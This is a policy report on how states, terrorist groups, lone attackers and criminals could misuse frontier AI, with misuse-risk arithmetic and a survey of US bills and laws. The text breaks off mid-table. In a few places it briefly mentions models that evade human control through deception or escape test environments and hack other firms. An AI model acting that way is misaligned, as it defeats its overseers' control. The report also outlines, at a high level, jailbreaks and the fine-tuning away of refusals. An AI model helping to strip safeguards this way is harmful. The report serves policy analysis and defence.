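# How foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals could misuse frontier AI, and what could stop them

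## What does it mean to misuse a frontier model?

Misuse of frontier AI is the deliberate use of the most capable AI models to do harm, such as planning an attack with a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. The possible attackers range from foreign intelligence services to lone individuals. American lawmakers base much of their case for regulating AI developers on what these attackers might do with the technology. The strength of that case depends on what each kind of attacker could do with a particular model that they could not do before.

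A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but the phrase has no fixed technical meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses it loosely for "particularly capable general-purpose AI", while many US bills set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. The same model can draft letters, answer questions about virology and write software, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

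Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers hold back the training data and code. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot then undo the release. Websites can delete their own copies, but not the ones on other people's machines.

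### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. This definition excludes accidents.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that operates software on its own, shuts down a hospital's network. If an extortion gang told it to, that is misuse. If a hospital administrator gave it a careless instruction, that is an accident. If the agent acted against its operator's wishes, researchers call it misalignment, or loss of control if nobody can regain control of the system. These cases need different remedies. Checking customers' identities might keep the gang out, but the administrator and the misaligned agent's operator would both pass the check.

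Official documents do not always distinguish between these cases. The institute took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 executive order. A single sentence of that order covered models that make weapons easier for non-experts to build, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The institute's appendix on chemistry and biology also suggests that developers consider researchers who do harm through poor safety practice, which would ordinarily be called an accident.

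### Attackers, tasks and safeguards

A threat actor is a person, group or state that intends harm and might use AI to do it. Threat actors differ widely in skill, money and patience, so a warning that "bad actors" might misuse AI is too vague to be much use. A threat model specifies who would attack, what access to the AI they would have, what task they would use it for and what harm would result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write a very similar description before they train a model, and notes that one capability may need several. For example, a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automatic discovery of software flaws in different ways.

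Developers have often been vaguer than that. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026. One company, Magic, described the cyber attacker it feared as having the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

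These policies focus mainly on attacks on computer networks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both draw on dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher has to understand how a virus infects cells, and a network engineer looks for the same flaws as an intruder in order to fix them. A developer whose model couldn't help with any such questions would fail many honest users.

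A safeguard is any measure meant to keep attackers from getting or using a model's help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. Some also reserve sensitive features for users whose identity and purpose they have verified, and guard the weights of closed models against theft. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

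### Four ways to get hold of a model

Which safeguards an attacker meets depends on the way in.

1. An account with the developer. The attacker signs up like any other customer, perhaps under a false name, and has to get past all the developer's safeguards. The developer can watch for suspicious use and close the account.
2. A lenient host. Another company or individual runs the model on its own machines and asks fewer questions. The model may be a closed one under licence or an open-weight one, possibly with its refusals removed. The attacker needs no special hardware, and the original developer may see nothing.
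3. Downloaded weights. The attacker runs an open-weight model privately and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing. Nobody is watching, though the largest models demand substantial computing power and expertise.
4. Stolen or copied capability. An intruder or a disloyal employee takes the weights of a closed model, something of which Bengio and colleagues knew no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Alternatively, the attacker collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is distillation, and it copies some of the ability without touching the weights.

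An attacker who fails by one route can switch to a model that will help. This is called substitution. One route can also open another. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which people without the team's skills can then download and run. The difficulty of removing a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up with a model that lacks it.

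### What the model adds

Uplift is how much using a model increases an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes help with the quality of attacks from help with their quantity. A model might let a gang write malicious software that it couldn't write before, or send far more of the fraudulent emails it already knew how to write.

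Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it without. The difference in their results is the estimated uplift. Turning that estimate into a rule is harder. Amazon's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold at "material uplift" for a non-expert trying to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for never defining how much uplift is material.

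Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools, including other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) bases its assessment of open models on this idea. A model adds little risk if attackers could get the same information from a search engine or a rival model, even if its answers look alarming.

A great deal therefore depends on the baseline, the level of risk without the model in question, and more than one choice is defensible. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who use little or no AI. Bengio and colleagues compare a new model with existing models as well as with other technology, so their baseline can rise with every release.

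Even a baseline without AI can be hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts yearly global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, but the choice of baseline still matters, because a 10% increase caused by AI would be $50 billion on the first and less than $2 billion on the second.

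### A simple formula

The basic arithmetic of misuse fits on one line:

Expected successful attacks = number of actors who try × chance that each succeeds

"Expected" means an average, so the values can be fractions. For example, 0.2 attacks a year means an average of one every five years. The figures in the table are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| Who tries in a year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Expected attacks without | Expected attacks with | Added by the model |
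|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unskilled groups | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 expert teams | 10% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model quadruples an unskilled group's chance and multiplies an expert team's by only 1.2, but the experts gain more in percentage points, 2 against 0.3. Both descriptions are correct, so readers can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing whether it is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025), for instance, uses the ratio. Where the additional attacks come from also depends on how many groups of each kind there are. In the table, most come from unskilled groups because there are forty times as many of them as expert teams. With 20 unskilled groups instead of 200, the model would add 0.06 attacks among them, fewer than among the experts.

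An unskilled group's chance of success can stay low even with a model's help, because the group must still get through the other stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues treat many attacks as a chain of stages that must all succeed, and multiply the chances together. If a group has a 10% chance of getting through each of three stages, its overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raises one stage's chance from 10% to 40% raises the overall chance to 0.4%, as in the table. Even if the model made that stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 1%, because the other two stages would be as hard as before. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly notes that a model may help with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that serious harm often also takes physical equipment and a means of distribution.

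The choice of baseline changes the answer here too. If an older model that anyone can download had already raised the unskilled groups' chance to 0.3%, the new model would add 0.2 attacks instead of 0.6. This smaller figure leaves out what earlier models added. If three releases in a row each raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, each would add only 0.2 attacks, but together they would add 0.6. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up, in which each release looks acceptable on its own.

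### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a crude attack the same weight as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply by a third term, the harm from each successful attack, and then subtract the total without AI from the total with it. In the invented example, the unskilled groups account for six times as many additional attacks as the experts. If an expert team's attack did ten times the harm of an amateur one, most of the additional harm would still come from the experts. A model can also increase the harm from each attack, for example by helping extortionists get a larger ransom.

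Access is also missing. Anterola and colleagues account for it with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can reach through a developer's service, lower if the developer admits only selected users, and can exceed 1 for open weights. These values are assumptions, and they concede that this part of their model has the weakest evidence.

A model might draw in less sophisticated attackers as well as speed up those already active, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. Suppose another 100 unskilled groups try because of the model, bringing the total from 200 to 300. At a 0.4% chance each, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 1.2. The model has then added 1.0 rather than 0.6, though about 299 of the 300 attempts would still fail.

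*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses real estimates to make this kind of calculation for one narrow case, a lone attacker who starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti supposed that future AI would enable a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan the attack. The number of people able to do it rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the additional people are not trained biologists and Righetti assumed they would be much less likely to try, even after doubling their rate of attempts to account for AI's encouragement. Once severity is included, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

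These estimates are judgements based on very few past cases. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 0.6% with AI. Righetti's own range was 0.15% to 13%, and the central estimate without the AI was also 0.15%.

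## Whom and what do US bills and laws on frontier AI guard against?

US bills on frontier AI rarely contain a complete threat model. Some identify the attacker but leave the harm vague, while others define the harm precisely without mentioning an attacker. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main federal bills. The binding rules came from a few states, and President Trump had issued an executive order that relies on developers' cooperation.

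### Terrorists and adversarial states

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) gives the plainest description of an attacker. Its findings warn that "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" could one day use advanced models to cause widespread harm. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill in December 2024. It covered only CBRN and cyber risks, and would have created a Commerce Department office to oversee them but barred the office from requiring developers to test for anything else.

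Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to test it and send the results to the office. An under secretary would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the safeguards were insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The bill also covered the computing power needed to build a model. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to check their foreign customers and record their names, internet addresses, locations and ultimate owners. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a centre would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the reports would have shown who could train a covered model.

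These checks are suited to stopping a foreign government that wants to train its own model. They would have done little to stop a terrorist with an ordinary chatbot account, because S. 5616 required no identity check on people who only use a model. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The following September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes a risk of weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". It also includes threats to critical infrastructure, models that deceive their operators and damage to labour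 markets, so misuse is only one of the bill's concerns.

Two of those terms refer to official lists. The Commerce Department keeps the list of foreign adversaries as part of its rules on foreign technology in US networks. It can add a foreign government or person for conduct that significantly harms American security, if that conduct forms a long-term pattern or includes serious instances. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the list contained China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

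The secretary of state designates foreign terrorist organisations under the Immigration and Nationality Act. A group qualifies if it is foreign, engages in terrorism or has the capability and intent to do so, and threatens US nationals or national security. The list includes Islamic State, al-Qaeda and, since February 2025, several Latin American drug cartels, so it covers some organised crime. Ransomware gangs are generally on neither list, and an American extremist acting alone cannot be on either. Both might count as "another adversary", but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

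The labels make little difference to what a developer would have to do. It would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Government testers would attack the model with jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect in the real world. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model proved easy to weaponise would still have complied by taking part.

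### Theft by a "covered nation"

Neither Senate bill says much about an attacker who copies a model instead of using it. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, addressed that case in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to a larger bill. He listed six kinds of "covered artificial intelligence security risk":

- substantial help with a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon
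- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that could lead to any of these
- theft, weaponisation or development of AI by a covered nation in a way that significantly threatens national security
- vulnerability to unauthorised use, copying of weights, distillation or tampering, if this would probably lead to one of the first four harms or would benefit a covered nation

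"Covered nation" comes from defence procurement law and means China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Latta's wording also covers companies that those governments own, control or direct. A criminal gang's copying of a model would count only if it created a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms. A Senate text begins its definition of the same risks with the same words, and a separate Senate bill, S. 5252, concerns the extraction of closed models.

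Latta's list matters because of the antitrust exemption attached to it. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. The amendment would let companies share information about a listed risk in good faith and only for security purposes. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release or use if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. A company sued over such cooperation would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption, and the attorney general or the commission could ask a court to stop an arrangement they considered unreasonably anticompetitive.

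Sharing information would probably do more against misuse than joint delays. A developer that closes an extortion gang's account can't stop the gang from opening one with a rival, but it can warn the rival. But the exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts, and a company suspected of distilling a model may itself be a competitor. Developers who wanted to shut that company out together might have to use the provision on joint limits and notify the government first.

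### Measuring the harm instead

By contrast, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mentions no class of attacker. The law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

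The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

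New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had originally passed a version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers then rewrote the act largely on the Californian model. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a similar measure, the only one of the three states' measures to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with European and industry rules by the think tank CSIS, observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

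Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill borrows much of California's definition, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and it also names no attacker. But it adds cyber weapons to the clause on help with weapons, so it could cover a gang that directs a model step by step through a cyberattack. California's definition excludes such an attack because a person is supervising the model. The bill also makes any theft of model weights a reportable incident, whereas California requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death or injury.

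The duties increase with the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly independent audit. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed organisation would assess safety measures at least every six months.

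Under the July bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The secretary could limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access. This is the closest the bill comes to dealing with a specific attacker, since an order might cut off one group of customers without affecting others.

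Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 focuses on cyber capability and calls for early access to new models. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the arrangement as a voluntary 30-day review. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's new interest in such risks to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

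The table compares the bills and statutes. It omits the executive order, which began as a voluntary scheme.

| Measure | Attacker named | Harm covered | Access route covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | Terrorists and adversarial states | CBRN and cyber threats | Released models, stolen weights, chips and cloud services | Test models before release; check foreign buyers of computing power |
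| S. 2938 (2025 bill) | Foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organisations, other adversaries | Weaponisation, infrastructure threats, loss of control, social and economic harms | Released models, including open weights | Take part in government testing |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Released models, internal use, stolen weights | Publish a safety framework; report incidents |
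| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | None | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | As in California, with faster reports |
| Latta amendment (2026 proposal) | Covered nations, for theft and copying | CBRN and cyber weapons, infrastructure disruption, loss of control | Theft, distillation, unauthorised use, tampering | None; companies may cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | None | As in California, plus help with cyber weapons | Released models, internal use, stolen weights | Report; larger developers also undergo audits |

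Rules that define the harm have one clear advantage over rules that name the attacker, because a pathogen is as dangerous in the hands of an American acting alone as in those of a listed terrorist group. A developer often can't tell which of them is using its model. The drawback is that a developer can comply with a rule about harm without ever deciding whom it is trying to stop.

### What the damage threshold leaves out

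Most crimes are too small to meet the $1 billion threshold. The cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 came from hundreds of thousands of separate complaints. A gang that used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 20,000 people would take $200 million, a fifth of the threshold. Even a larger total might not qualify, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify whether related thefts count as a single incident.

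The definition restricts the model's role as well as the size of the harm. Theft and extortion count only when the model commits them without meaningful human oversight, so even a $1 billion fraud would not qualify if people ran it and the model only wrote the messages. Much terrorism would also fall outside the definition, because under the bill a model's help counts only if it is with CBRN or cyber weapons. If a model helped someone plan a mass shooting or a bombing with conventional explosives, the attack would not qualify however many people died.

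There is a reasonable case for these limits. Fraud and murder are already crimes, and a developer that had to treat every scam as a catastrophe would file so many trivial reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. The limits are harder to defend where they affect the reporting of failed attacks. Under the July text, misuse becomes a critical safety incident only when it causes harm. If a developer discovered that a group was using its model to work on a pathogen, and closed the account before anyone was hurt, it would not have to report it unless the group had also tampered with the weights or the model had escaped control. Failed attempts are some of the best evidence of how many people try, which is half of the basic formula for misuse risk.

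### Help that is already public

The FRONTIER Act's definition also leaves out help that attackers could get elsewhere. In the July text, the clause on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". A separate exclusion removes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model.

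The overlap comes from how the federal bill changed the wording of California's law. California's law has the same exclusion, but its weapons clause refers to "expert-level" assistance. The federal bill keeps the exclusion and replaces "expert-level" with "not publicly available".

As a result, the bill appears to contain two baselines. Suppose a new closed model gives the same help with a pathogen as a rival's open-weight model already does. The exclusion doesn't apply, because the open-weight model is itself a foundation model, so the new model's help still looks like a potential catastrophic risk. But the new model's developer could cite the weapons clause and argue that the help is publicly available, because anyone can download the open-weight model. Taken literally, that argument would excuse almost any model on general release, since the public can get its help from the model itself.

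A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave the words about foundation models with almost no effect. It is more sensible to read both provisions as comparing the help a model gives with what people could find without general-purpose AI. Developers could not then excuse a new model by pointing to an older one, and small increases in risk from successive releases would still add up. The drawback is that a developer might have to block help that attackers can already download, which would deny them very little.

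The baseline in S. 5616 fell between these two. It was what a person could do without a covered frontier model, so it would have included attackers' use of smaller models but not their use of a rival's frontier model.

The exclusion covers publicly available "information" but not "assistance". Published papers may contain every fact about a laboratory method, but a reader can't get a diagnosis of a particular failed experiment from them. A model that diagnosed the failure would be giving assistance that was not publicly available, even if it relied entirely on public facts.

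### What a compute threshold misses

Apart from Latta's amendment, every measure in the table applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will use before training begins, and applying the threshold doesn't require agreement on how to test for danger. But the number of operations doesn't directly measure how much a model could help an attacker.

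Efficient developers can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but later developers can use the same efficiencies. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can reduce the total further, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't count the computing that went into the stronger model.

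Specialised models are another gap. S. 5616 expressly included models designed for biology or chemistry, but only if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of these thresholds counts the computing used to run a model after training, though an attacker may get better results by letting it work for longer or by running many copies.

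The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse over time, because it lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The under secretary must take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware, but these let developers reach a given ability with less computing. If models below the threshold gained a dangerous capability, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

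### Foreign developers and open weights

As written, the federal bills extend beyond American companies. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and S. 5616 covered models accessible to users in the United States. A Chinese company that published a large enough model for Americans to download would probably have duties under either bill. The FRONTIER Act would require an audit only if the company also met the revenue and spending tests.

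The attorney general could sue for penalties, but a developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore the judgment. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. An American cloud company might therefore have to stop hosting the model if it did so in partnership with the developer, but might not if it had downloaded the weights independently.

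The order would also apply to altered versions of the model, such as those with safeguards removed, and to later models distilled from it (trained largely on its outputs), but it would still bind only the same people. A stranger who downloads the weights and trains away the refusals would usually be outside the order, because they have no connection with the developer. If the developer is American, the same power could be much more useful before release, when nobody else has a copy of the model.

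### Three objections

Some critics think the bills demand too much. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that most developers would escape the heavier duties. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it concentrates on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The spending test supports him, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford a yearly audit.

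The audit's effect is less certain, because it would check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, and Zhang found that some frameworks describe no attacker. A company could pass its audit and still be unprepared for an obvious threat, unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements had made it plan for one. Only the largest developers would have an outsider judge whether their safeguards were adequate, and the standard for that judgment would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

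Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, has caused more trouble. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have blocked a broad range of state AI laws for three years. Bullock called its safety provisions the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged the draft harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption. DLA Piper warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

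The July bill narrowed the override of state law to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over privacy, consumer protection and child safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced that the change had satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft and now supports the bill. But California's and New York's laws regulate almost exactly those three subjects. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it does not make clear whether existing obligations count as new.

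Other critics consider the proposals too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation received the July bill more favorably, but with reservations. The sponsors' best answer to such criticism is the emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached".

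To restrict a model under this section, the secretary must find that a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". The section would also become the executive branch's only means of restricting a model because of such a risk. This power suits a sudden discovery that a released model will help anyone build a weapon. But a slow rise in extortion, or a gradual improvement in amateurs' chances of making a pathogen, might never look imminent.

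### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The federal effort stalled in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in mid-September, and Trump still opposed regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills cleared by House committees over the summer had reached the floor.

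Sponsors then returned with stronger proposals. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, create civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. It would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Jacobs justified it by pointing to companies whose models escape test environments and hack other firms. Her statement doesn't mention terrorists, criminals or foreign adversaries, who were the whole reason for S. 5616 two years earlier.

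By 4 December the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Trahan has therefore dropped the override of those laws, the most disputed part of the July text. Her bill remains the least prescriptive of the three. Schiff's would go furthest, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

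The administration's position has also shifted since June. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the White House already does. They also write that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, after their gains in the November elections. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Londono expects the new members to want tougher rules, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

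## How do states, terrorist groups, lone attackers and criminals differ?

To predict what a model would add to an attacker's capabilities, a developer needs to know what the attacker already has. The developer can't tell how capable an attacker is from a legal label such as "foreign terrorist organisation".

### Six attributes

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes and divides each into tiers. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models. Domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about the relevant field, such as virology or network intrusion, without a model's help. Infrastructure is the equipment and access the attacker already has, while money covers anything else they could buy.

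| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: types prompts into existing services | Intermediate: runs a model independently | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: goes beyond known methods |
| Domain knowledge | Uninformed: lacks relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: can plan an approach | Skilled: works and solves problems independently | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery |
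| Organisation | Siloed: one to four people | Group: about 4–12, informal leadership | Specialised: 12–30, defined roles | Structured: 30–100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, knowledge outlasts individual members |
| Infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted access, as to a university laboratory | Dedicated: its own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large facilities run over long periods | – |
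| Money | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–$50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–$1 million | High: $1–10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time | Impulsive: under a day | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

Zhang based the money tiers on what past attacks cost, and the time tiers on two sources that measure different things. In the first, a set of 272 American terrorism cases, a quarter of the attackers planned for 20 days or less and almost all finished within three years. The second is the security company Mandiant's record of how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. A month of planning a bombing and a month inside a company's network therefore fall in the same tier, although the intruder may have spent many more weeks preparing to break in.

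The attributes are separate because an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. Zhang gives two examples. A radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology has training, several months and the use of a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and no accomplices. A gang of five hackers has rented infrastructure and up to $1 million, but knows little about its target and wants results within a week. The researcher mostly needs help with planning, while the gang needs information, a difference that would be lost if both were simply rated "moderately capable". The tiers can be awkward to apply. Zhang rates the researcher's skill with AI as intermediate, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the basic tier better.

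### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND of how intruders might steal a model, ranks attackers by capability on a single scale. Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
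| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
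| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The levels describe operations, so one state can work at more than one level. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations could each run more than 100 level-four operations a year, but only a handful at level five. Employees are in level three because of their access. They usually have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but a company has to invest about as much to defend itself against them as against a syndicate.

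An attacker's level matters more for some methods of attack than for others. RAND consulted experts on the chance that an attack on an average technology company would bring an intruder closer to a model's weights. For social engineering (tricking people into giving access), the estimate was 40–60% for an amateur and over 80% for a crime syndicate. For finding and using a software flaw that nobody else knew about, it was at most 20% for the amateur and 60–80% for the syndicate. Placing an agent on the company's staff was largely limited to states. These estimates date from 2024, and the amateur's figure for unknown flaws is probably too low now that there are models as good at hacking as Mythos.

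A single scale helps a company decide how much security to buy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of training methods. It notes that a stolen method is worth little to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though the thief might sell it to someone who has them. The scale is less useful for weapons because it measures skill at breaking into organisations. A group could have the staff and money for level four but nobody who knows how to grow bacteria.

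### Four kinds of attacker

The table applies Zhang's tiers to four attackers. The lone attacker and the criminal group are Zhang's two examples, except that the researcher's skill with AI is lowered to basic. The tiers for the state and the terrorist group are rough estimates.

| | State intelligence service | Terrorist organisation | Lone attacker | Criminal group |
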